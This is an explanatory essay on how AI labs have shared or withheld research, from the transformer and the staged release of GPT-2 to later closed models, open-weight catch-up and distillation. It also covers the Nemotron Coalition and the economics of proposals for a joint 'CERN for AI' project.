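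Companies' share of papers rose at all ten major AI conferences covered by *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). Before 2012, their share had been about the same as elsewhere in computer science. Estimates of the exact levels vary by source. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) collects several informal counts for ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) covers language-processing conferences such as ACL and EMNLP, and includes only the 100 largest technology companies.

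| Conference | Period | Papers with a company author |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 2017 | 20–25% |
| ICML | 2018 | 45% |
| ICML and NeurIPS | 2019 | 22% |
| ACL | 2013–2015 | 5% |
| ACL | 2019–2021 | 20% |
| EMNLP | 2013–2015 | 3% |
| EMNLP | 2019–2021 | About 25% |

The three machine-learning figures come from different studies, so they don't show that company participation rose in 2018 and fell a year later. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which counts companies of every size, puts their share of NLP papers below 25 percent from 2002 to 2018, with a peak of 36 percent in 2022.

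Much of the growth came from joint work with universities. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019. The share written jointly by company and university researchers rose by 3.6 percentage points a year, while the share from companies alone held steady. Company papers covered two fashionable subjects about two years before university papers did. Researchers also cited company papers more, perhaps partly because companies had hired the most successful academics.

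### From attention to BERT

The technology behind today's language models came out of this exchange. In 2014, a typical neural network for translation encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and it translated long sentences less well. That September, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working mainly in Montreal, published a solution called attention. Before producing each word, their network used the whole original sentence again, giving more weight to the words most relevant to the next one. Google built attention into a new version of its translation service in 2016.

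These networks still read one word after another, which made training slow. In May 2017 Facebook published a faster translation network that handled all the words of the original sentence at once. Google's *Attention Is All You Need* followed in June with the transformer, which used attention to relate words to each other and could also process them in parallel. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, against 26.4 for Facebook's best system. The transformer also used residual connections, shortcuts between layers that Microsoft had introduced in its winning 2015 ImageNet entry to make deep networks easier to train.

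OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published GPT a year later. It trained a transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little further on each task, such as answering questions. OpenAI didn't have to discover that attention could work without recurrence or convolution, or work out which sizes and settings to try first, because Google had published its comparisons. Google researchers had also shown in 2015 that learning to predict text could prepare a network for other tasks. The collection of books came from researchers in Toronto and at MIT.

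Google responded to GPT with BERT in October 2018. GPT predicted each word from only the words to its left, whereas Google hid 15 percent of the words in a text and trained BERT to guess them from the words on both sides. Google made one version the same size as GPT for comparison. On a shared set of language tests, GPT averaged 75.1, the BERT of equal size 79.6, and a larger BERT 82.1. More than half of the improvement therefore came without a bigger model, though BERT had also trained on more text. Google soon released the code and the trained models.

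| Date | Lab | New result | Main things taken from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Montreal | Attention | Earlier translation networks |
| June 2017 | Google | Transformer | Attention, Microsoft's residual connections |
| June 2018 | OpenAI | GPT | Google's transformer, a public collection of books |
| October 2018 | Google | BERT | OpenAI's way of adapting one model to many tasks |
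| July 2019 | Facebook | RoBERTa | Google's BERT, with longer training and more text |

Nobody can say how much time publication saved at each step. Ideas would have spread anyway as people changed jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT's inventors, had worked on translation networks at Google before he helped found OpenAI. But publication gave OpenAI a tested design to start from and let Google compare its own idea directly with OpenAI's. Google received a patent on the transformer in October 2019 but did not use it to stop its rivals.

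### When free release pays

Economists call this pattern collective invention. Competitors openly release technical results and build on each other's without a contract. The term comes from *Collective invention* (Allen, 1983), a study of ironmakers in Cleveland, a district of north-east England, between about 1850 and 1875. A firm that built a taller blast furnace, or blew hotter air into it, reported the results to engineering societies and journals, and the next firm went a little further. Furnaces grew from about 50 feet to 80 and used less fuel.

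Nuvolari's *Open source software development* explains why the ironmakers gained from sharing their results, and most of the reasons also apply to the AI labs. No theory could predict how a new furnace would perform, so ironmakers learned from what others had tried. AI researchers were in much the same position, and a published experiment saved rivals the cost of running it.

The engineers who designed the furnaces worked for one firm after another, so they wanted people to hear about their successes. Bostrom points to the same motive in AI, where talented young researchers have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A company that forbade publication would have struggled to hire them. One researcher interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) compared the big conferences to industry fairs where all the large companies recruit. Even Apple, famous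 for secrecy, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish.

Most of the ironmakers also owned ore in the district or the right to mine it. When any local furnace became more efficient, that ore became more valuable, so a firm gained even from a rival's improvement. Similarly, Google and Facebook made most of their money from advertising, and better methods for handling language and images improved their products even if competitors used them too. They also had data and computers that most readers of their papers lacked. OpenAI fits this explanation less well because it had no such business, but as a nonprofit funded by donations it had little to lose by publishing.

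Rivals can also share more selectively. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American minimill companies, which make steel from scrap. Ten said they traded secret know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free. The eleventh, which von Hippel had picked because others called it an exception, thought it had nothing to learn.

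In von Hippel's model, trading know-how pays when the value to each firm of a trick that both know, R, is greater than the extra value of keeping it exclusive, ΔR. Suppose each of two mills knows one trick that the other doesn't. A trick is worth $10,000 to each mill if both know it, and $14,000 to a mill that has it to itself, so ΔR is $4,000. Each mill earns $20,000 with a trade and $14,000 without one. If an exclusive trick were worth $25,000, ΔR would be $15,000, and each mill would earn more by not trading.

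Von Hippel's aerospace engineers behaved accordingly. They normally helped each other, but stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract and started again after the award.

A mill that takes a trick and gives none back does even better, with $24,000, but engineers at other mills soon stop taking its calls. AI labs couldn't punish each other this way, because a lab that published nothing could still read everyone else's papers. So the hope of getting something back can't explain why labs published. Publishing itself had to bring some benefit, such as easier hiring, that was worth more than secrecy. Before 2020 it often did, because few labs earned much by selling AI directly.

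Secrecy tends to become more valuable as a technology matures. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (2019), argue that firms can share freely while a new technology still competes with an older, costlier one. Suppose a yard of cloth costs 10 cents to make on a handloom and 6 cents on a power loom. While there are too few power looms to supply everyone, handlooms keep the price at about 10 cents. A mill that cuts its cost to 5 cents then earns 5 cents a yard whether or not its neighbour copies the improvement. Once power looms supply the whole market, competition pushes the price down to 6 cents, and the mill earns 1 cent a yard if it keeps the improvement secret and nothing if it gives it away.

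American weaving followed this course. Inventors shared many power-loom designs between 1817 and 1833, while a shortage of skilled mechanics and managers slowed their spread. By 1835 a yard of coarse cloth took 8.3 minutes of labour on a power loom, down from 39.6 on a handloom. After power looms had replaced handlooms, inventors patented all the significant improvements of the next two decades.

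Neural networks in the 2010s were at a similar early stage. They were replacing older software inside existing products, and people who could build them were scarce. The theory predicts that labs would share less once they sold similar AI models to the same customers, as they did after 2020.

### Shared results, separate plans

The labs shared results and some software. Each still paid for its own research, chose its own projects and set its own pace. The only promise to do otherwise was OpenAI's conditional pledge in 2018 to assist a rival that came close to building highly advanced AI first.

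In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that only share results cut their research, but the AI labs expanded theirs. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. One difference is that the firms in the model gain from research only by cutting costs in a market they share, while the labs gained recruits and better products in partly separate markets. The labs could also hold back whatever they considered too valuable to publish. Spending would probably have grown without open publication too, because neural networks were suddenly working well. The labs' experience therefore shows only that sharing does not always cause free riding.

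Publication also did little to prevent labs from duplicating work in progress. Between January and June 2018, three groups published methods of training a network on ordinary text and then using it for other language tasks. The groups were partly exploring different approaches, since only OpenAI used a transformer, which proved the most fruitful choice. A joint laboratory could have compared the three approaches earlier, though it might also have dropped one. Conference papers seldom reported failed experiments, so labs probably repeated many of each other's failures.

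### Bostrom on openness and later races

Bostrom distinguished between one lab choosing to publish and a rule that makes every lab publish. If one lab chooses to be more open, others can use its findings without losing their own reasons to invest, which Bostrom thought would probably speed progress, especially in basic research. A general rule would also reduce duplicated work and spare developers from patent thickets, but each lab could expect to earn less from a discovery and might spend less on finding one. The rule could therefore speed or slow progress overall. In either case, Bostrom expected the effect to be modest, partly because so much AI research was already public.

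Bostrom worried more about how openness would affect the gap between labs. If every lab has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more labs will be near the front when AI becomes dangerous. If it takes six months to make a new system safe after it first works, a lab that is a year ahead can wait that long and keep its lead, but a lab that is two months ahead can't. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable. Labs that share code may also build systems with the same hidden flaw, so having several competing systems might offer less protection than it seems to.

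The race models of the 1980s support part of this argument, since firms in several of them try hardest when they are close together. Google and OpenAI did overtake each other within months in 2018. But openness can also weaken the motive to race, because labs lose less by coming second if they expect to share the benefits whoever wins. For this reason Bostrom suggested that rivals hold shares in each other or form joint research ventures.

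A lab might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing now and stopping later. Bostrom saw some merit in this, because most early findings would have spread by the final stage anyway. But a lab that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing, so its rivals have little reason to relax.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with more than ten times as many parameters as GPT, trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any passage in fluent English. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this decision to concern that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online,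 or produce abuse and spam in bulk.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could build a similar model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It published a version about a quarter of the full size and gave larger ones to outside partners who were studying misuse and defences against it. It considered, among other things, how soon others could copy the model and whether anyone was already misusing it. A version half the full size followed in August. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or actual misuse changed its mind. It published the full model in November.

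By then two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and released their own full-sized copy, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. They had also collected a public substitute for GPT-2's training data, which Facebook used to train RoBERTa.

Protecting a commercial lead was probably not OpenAI's main reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model, although it set up a for-profit company in March 2019. It published its method on the first day and lent the model to outsiders, which a lab trying mainly to stay ahead of its rivals would be unlikely to do. For about nine months, the staged release made it harder for people without much money or skill to misuse GPT-2. It did much less to slow other labs, because they already knew from the paper that a larger model trained on more text would work.

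## Closed labs and jointly built open models, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI eventually released all of GPT-2, but it did not let people download GPT-3. In May 2020 it published a paper describing the new model's design, its 175 billion parameters and its training text. From June, customers could use the model through an online interface, while the model itself stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI argued that selling access would pay for more research and let it cut off anyone who misused the model.

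Other groups that wanted such a model had to pay for the training again. Meta, formerly Facebook, trained one of the same size, OPT, and offered it to researchers in May 2022 with a log of the problems encountered during training. BLOOM, a similar model from an open project with more than a thousand participants, followed in July. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, counts both among the key open models for research. The two projects repeated much of OpenAI's work, but they gave outsiders models they could examine.

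### Why the methods disappeared too

With its next major model, OpenAI stopped publishing the method as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's abilities and safety but leaves out its size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Without published details, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) could only estimate that GPT-4 needed about 28 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text if it resembled GPT-3, but perhaps 2 trillion if it used only part of its network for each token.

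Google DeepMind became more secretive too. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the lab was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the lab also held back results that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's.

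Bessen and Nuvolari's theory predicts the commercial reason, since the labs were competing for the same customers after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

The safety reason is strongest for a model's weights, its trained parameters, because a lab can't take them back once people have downloaded them. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

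Safety is a weaker reason for hiding a model's size, because knowing the size helps a competitor plan more than it helps a criminal. Safety also doesn't explain why DeepMind would withhold unflattering results. The labs probably had both safety and commercial motives, but the details they withheld mostly fit the commercial one.

### Rebuilding what a rival already knew

The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that one start-up head feared the new rules would slow progress. They could do so by making other researchers repeat work. This had already happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind announced its success in late 2020 but published the details only on July 15, 2021. In the meantime, a university team used a broad outline of the method to build its own system, RoseTTAFold,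 which it published on the same day. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts RoseTTAFold's accuracy at about 80 percent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 reached 90. If DeepMind had published at once, the team could have started from AlphaFold 2.

The clearest case among language models began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model and hid the raw reasoning from users, but several labs had their own reasoning models within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 after 130 days, with its weights and a paper that explained the training and described two failed approaches.

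How quickly R1 and its successors caught up depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 essay, puts the lag at about 4.3 months, based on R1 passing several of the score thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to pass. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined several benchmarks and found that an improved R1 caught up after 8.5 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open model had matched o1 after 11 months on a private test of unfamiliar machine-learning tasks.

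Some of this work was parallel research that had started before o1 came out. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. DeepSeek may also have found a more efficient method, since Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Epoch also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, a well-staffed rival needed to know little more than that the idea worked.

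Nobody has measured the total cost of such repetition. But Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs with much less computing power than the leaders, use more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments must be original, but the two labs could presumably skip many of the others if the leaders' methods leaked completely.

Labs can therefore duplicate a lot of work even when the lag between them is short. Suppose one lab spends 100 on experiments to find a method, and each rival, knowing that it works, can rebuild it for 30. Five rivals may all catch up within months, but together they spend 150 rebuilding a method the first lab already had.

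### How far behind are the open models?

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from three to ten months. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, each use an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* separates tests with public questions from those with private questions. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, both measure hacking skill.

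| Test | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch's general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch's hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka's general index | December 2026 | 93 days |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that developers of open models have, deliberately or not, tuned their models to public test questions. The low figures in the table therefore probably understate the lag in everyday work. All of them also measure the lag from the closed model's release. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so a leader's head start in research can be months longer than the lag between products.

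The trend is less certain. Cloutier and colleagues found that in each new phase of AI, open models took about half as long to catch up as in the one before, and that they matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. But *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared and has grown since.

### What still leaks

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind made some departing staff wait up to a year before working in the industry. Epoch AI points out that people move in both directions between leading and trailing labs, and the richest labs can pay the most, so the leaders also learn from the followers.

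A rival can also put millions of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. DeepSeek did this with its own model, R1, using about 800,000 worked examples to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97. On hard science questions, it scored 62 percent and R1 scored 72, while the smallest version scored 34.

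Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers in this way. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab approach the leaders' general abilities with several times less computing power. That would not make up for a tenfold shortage, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation also transfers a model's abilities without revealing how its maker produced them, so a lab that wants to get ahead still has to do the research.

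Labs that release their weights give away much more. Moonshot based its July 2025 model, Kimi K2, closely on the architecture DeepSeek had published for V3, much as DeepSeek had used Alibaba's small models. This sharing helps labs that are short of chips, because they don't need to repeat experiments that other labs have published. R1's success also changed other companies' policies. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

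This resembles the collective invention of the 2010s, but the sharing is less complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Lambert lists licence terms that have become stricter as the models have improved. For example, Zhipu let anyone use GLM-5.2 freely, but the licence for GLM-5.3 requires the largest companies to pass a security review.

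Open releases have not visibly slowed the leading labs. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest period that Cloutier and colleagues studied, compared with every 120 days in the period before. Demand for AI and better research tools could explain the faster pace, so the figures don't show that close followers caused it. Gan's model implies that labs would hurry less if all of them published everything at once, but in this case only the followers publish.

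### The Nemotron Coalition

The closest thing to a research consortium in frontier AI is the Nemotron Coalition, which the chipmaker Nvidia (2026) announced on March 16. Its eight founding members were Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, Black Forest Labs, Sarvam, Perplexity, LangChain and Cursor. Some train large models, and others mainly build products on top of models.

Nvidia and Mistral are jointly developing the first base model, which Nvidia trains on its own cloud service. The other members contribute data, tests and expertise to the later stages of training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, offered tests based on what programmers need, and Sarvam offered its knowledge of Indian languages. The announcement mentions no membership fee, so Nvidia appears to carry most of the cost. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, paid dues that covered half of its budget.

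Members don't get exclusive use of the result either. Nvidia has promised to release the model openly and to base its Nemotron 4 family on it. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, Nvidia named itself as the developer and chose a licence that lets almost anyone use and change the model. If it does the same with the new model, that model will carry Nvidia's name, but outsiders will be able to use it as freely as members. Members instead gain influence over what the model does well, whereas SEMATECH's members could buy new machines months before anyone else.

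Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3 open models to enable multi-agent systems* (2025) notes that Nvidia can afford this because it earns its money from chips, and that it was filling a gap in American open models after Meta stopped updating Llama. If a business has $100 to spend on AI and a closed lab takes $40 of it as profit, a free model leaves up to $40 more for computing. Lambert calls this motive commoditising a complement. The Cleveland ironmakers who owned ore had a similar reason to share.

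OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founders. The closest link to a closed frontier lab is Cursor, which xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has since bought. The race models would predict the leaders' absence. Their absence also limits how far the coalition can advance the best technology, since the most valuable unpublished methods remain outside it.

The coalition may instead let its members do work they would not have done separately. Nvidia's Kari Briski told SiliconANGLE (2026) that building a frontier model is an investment "most organizations can’t make alone". If so, the coalition adds another strong open model, and total research spending may rise.

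Progress has not been especially quick. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced that the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027, and that cybersecurity companies had joined the coalition. At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about six models between the coalition's launch and that date. Nvidia is promoting the new model mainly for its efficiency, saying it generates text five times faster.

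Members have also continued to work separately. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) promotes Nvidia's desktop computers for running open models, including Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines built on its own. The coalition will reduce duplicated training only if members use the shared base model instead of their own.

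## Proposals for one shared frontier AI project, 2017 to 2026

The Nemotron Coalition brings together firms that mostly trail the leading labs. More ambitious proposals would have governments or the leading labs build advanced AI together. Supporters often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, made an early proposal for a joint laboratory in 2017, with the aim of speeding up AI. He thought that university groups were too small for the hardest problems, while companies preferred narrow problems that made money, a form of the old worry that firms do too little research. By October 2023, when he published *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, the main reason for wanting such a laboratory was safety.

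OpenAI promised in its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as systems that work largely on their own and do most paid work better than people. A typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

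Rivals could never rely much on this pledge, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether another lab was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. The pledge would also be easiest to keep if OpenAI were far behind, but it would matter least then. In race models where firms see each other's progress, a firm that falls well behind often gives up anyway, so a promise to stop changes the outcome only if the firm still has a good chance of winning.

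The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omitted its old charter's promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that the company would no longer do so. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise formally stands.

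### Four projects under one name

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that used the label "CERN for AI". It found that people used the label for at least four different things.

| What members would share | What the leading labs would do | Likely effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A public laboratory | Carry on, with one more competitor | Slightly faster, if the laboratory does good work |
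| A safety institute | Carry on, and let outsiders study their models | Little, unless its findings delay releases |
| European computing power | Carry on | Faster in Europe, little change at the frontier |
| A single frontier project | Join it or stop frontier training | Disputed |

CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers now called Cairne, has campaigned since 2018 for a public laboratory. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned computers and pre-commercial research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a safety institute that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. The London think tank Chatham House points out that such a body would depend on companies opening their best models to it.

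The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes moving the largest training runs into one facility and setting up an inspection agency. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* calls for a single project, named MAGIC, and a worldwide ban on large training runs outside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States, that would offer access to advanced chips as a reason to join.

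### A European laboratory and a merger of labs

The most detailed plan for a public laboratory comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be EU countries, other members of the European Economic Area, and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology.

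Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, with two independent expert boards to advise them. The plan's legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU body that can include private partners. Some research would go to outside universities and companies, but the laboratory would do its most sensitive work in-house. The centre's earlier report, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, also called for several levels of security.

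Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The EU, member countries and companies would pay most of it, and the laboratory would earn some money from licences and renting out computers. Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* puts the total at a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. But it averages about €11 billion a year, roughly a seventh of what Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

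Europe has so far committed much less. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with private companies. The lab will have a little over €1 billion at first and should open in the second quarter of 2027. A lab that size could do useful research but could hardly get ahead of the leading labs.

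Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants to merge the leading efforts. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and eventually become the leading developer of AI. Ideally, the United States would lead it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would join early, as would Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to making chips. Brundage hopes that every country will eventually take part and thinks the question of China's participation must be addressed soon.

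The members would first build data centres secure enough to stop even the most capable governments from stealing a model. They would then pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept before combining their chips, engineers and secret methods to build AI far more capable than people. Finally, they would share the benefits worldwide. Companies could join gradually. One might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent.

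Brundage gives no budget and does not say who would own the project or which results companies could sell. These gaps matter because the leading labs would give up their most valuable assets. Brundage also expects governments would have to grant special permission under antitrust law.

### How much would it resemble CERN?

CERN's founders pooled their money because no European country could afford to match American physics alone. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, attribute its success partly to a binding treaty, stable public funding, independence from industry, and a single site. Scientists from the member countries work there temporarily and take what they learn home. Hoos and Irgens, who help run Cairne, complain that the European Commission has called its planned supercomputers "akin to a CERN for AI" even though the supercomputers have almost none of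 these features.

The comparison with CERN is even weaker for a merger of frontier labs. CERN's members share a machine, publish what they learn from it, and don't lose any business by contributing to a new collider. AI labs sell competing products based on methods they keep secret, and several can already afford frontier training on their own.

CERN also avoids military work. Seifert recounts in *All sounds good except when you look* that Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who campaigned for a shared accelerator, was convinced that real science had to happen without the military. Governments would find it much harder to keep the most capable AI civilian, and Brundage calls military use one of the hardest parts of the plan.

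The other common comparison, a "Manhattan Project for AI", suggests a national project with military aims. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project is the closer comparison in one respect that matters for speed, because its leaders had a deadline and feared a rival. CERN also had competitors, including Fermilab near Chicago, but no government saw a rival laboratory's discoveries as a military threat.

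### Why one project might be faster

Each leading company has well under half of the computing power suitable for frontier AI, so a merged project could train larger models and run more experiments than any one of them. Brundage cautions that capabilities might grow by less than computing power does. Companies also use some of the chips to answer customers' questions, and a merged project could use those chips for research only by serving fewer people.

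The labs also know different things. Brundage notes that new results from one company often surprise the others, which suggests that their secret methods overlap only partly. Suppose three labs each have six methods that each cut training costs by 20 percent, and that three of the six are known to all the labs while the other three are known only to that lab. Together, the labs have twelve methods. If the savings from all twelve combine, a merged project could train the same model for about a quarter of what each lab now pays, though pooling these methods would bring that reduction only once.

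Merging would also end some duplicated work. The labs now train separate models on much the same public text, and they run many similar experiments before training. Merging would save the most if those experiments really are similar.

Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* argues that frontier research benefits from concentration, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all succeeded by combining huge computing power with dense groups of excellent researchers. Their success is good evidence against spreading a European budget over dozens of universities, but weaker evidence for merging the three companies, since they made their breakthroughs as competitors.

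Public money could also pay for larger training runs. It would make the most difference in Europe, where AI developers have less capital. American labs have raised large sums privately, and investors might contribute less to a project that governments controlled.

### Why one project might be slower

A single project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to hurry, as in the standard race models. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams inside the project might race each other, and that China might respond by merging its own labs and speeding up. A single project would weaken the motive to hurry much more if it also included Chinese labs.

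A merged project would probably also try fewer approaches. The Manhattan Project avoided this by funding several methods at once. Similarly, at CERN, separate teams built the ATLAS and CMS detectors for the same collider and analysed their data independently, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. An AI project could likewise give several teams a share of its chips. But a single management would still choose the teams, and it might reject an unfashionable idea for all of them.

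Shared decisions take time, as the long arguments over the site and research programme of Japan's VLSI laboratory showed. Brundage acknowledges that a CERN for AI could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He also worries that a member with its own secret project might vote to delay the joint one to give itself time to catch up.

One remedy is to give a single member most of the power. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models its plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Choosing which company builds the AI, or when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block either decision. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. This would avoid some bureaucracy, but other countries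 would have less reason to trust the project.

Safety and security conditions would slow the work by design. Brundage's coalition would prepare its defences and safety plans before pooling capability research, though the companies could keep advancing on their own until then. It might also divide its methods among separate teams, so that a spy or defector could take only some of them. The more it did this, the less the teams would learn from each other, and some of the duplication the merger had removed would return.

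Supporters reply that the project should be able to slow down when the danger is greatest. Suppose the leading American lab would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and the leading Chinese lab in 30. If the American labs merged and got there in 18, their lead would grow from 6 months to 12. They could then spend 6 months on safety and still keep the lead they would have had without merging. If China also merged its labs and got there in 24, the American lead would fall back to 6 months, and both countries would reach the dangerous level sooner.

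A ban on frontier training outside the project would make the pause more secure. The Intelsat plan would require member countries to seek approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, and it would cut off AI-related trade with countries that broke the rules. Such a monopoly could slow AI more reliably than a merger that left strong rivals outside. It would also concentrate a great deal of power, which was the main reason Forethought judged in a 2024 analysis that a single Western project would probably be harmful overall. The Intelsat plan tentatively favours an international project governed mainly by democracies.

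### Joint building or inspection

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supports a joint project for the last stage of developing AGI. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," and described an international equivalent of CERN where the best minds would take "the final steps" to AGI together, with help from philosophers, social scientists and economists.

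Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces these remarks from the newsletter of the journalist Robert Wright, who noted that supporting such a pause is easy when nobody expects the others to agree. The proposal is still notable because it comes from the head of a leading lab, and because Hassabis would have rivals join forces to take more care over the final steps, a purpose almost the reverse of what Marcus wanted in 2017.

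Some safety advocates think building AI jointly is a distraction. They argue that a new European laboratory would start well behind the leading companies and would not slow any of them down. A merger combined with a pause might help, but the companies would resist it. These critics would rather have governments agree on limits and then create an agency to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, because they think the world lacks enforcement rather than research.

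Inspection would be easier to start because the labs could keep their own research, products and customers. But they would keep duplicating each other's work and still have a reason to race up to whatever limit governments set. A single project could remove more of that rivalry, but it would need inspectors too, to make sure nobody outside it was training a more capable model.

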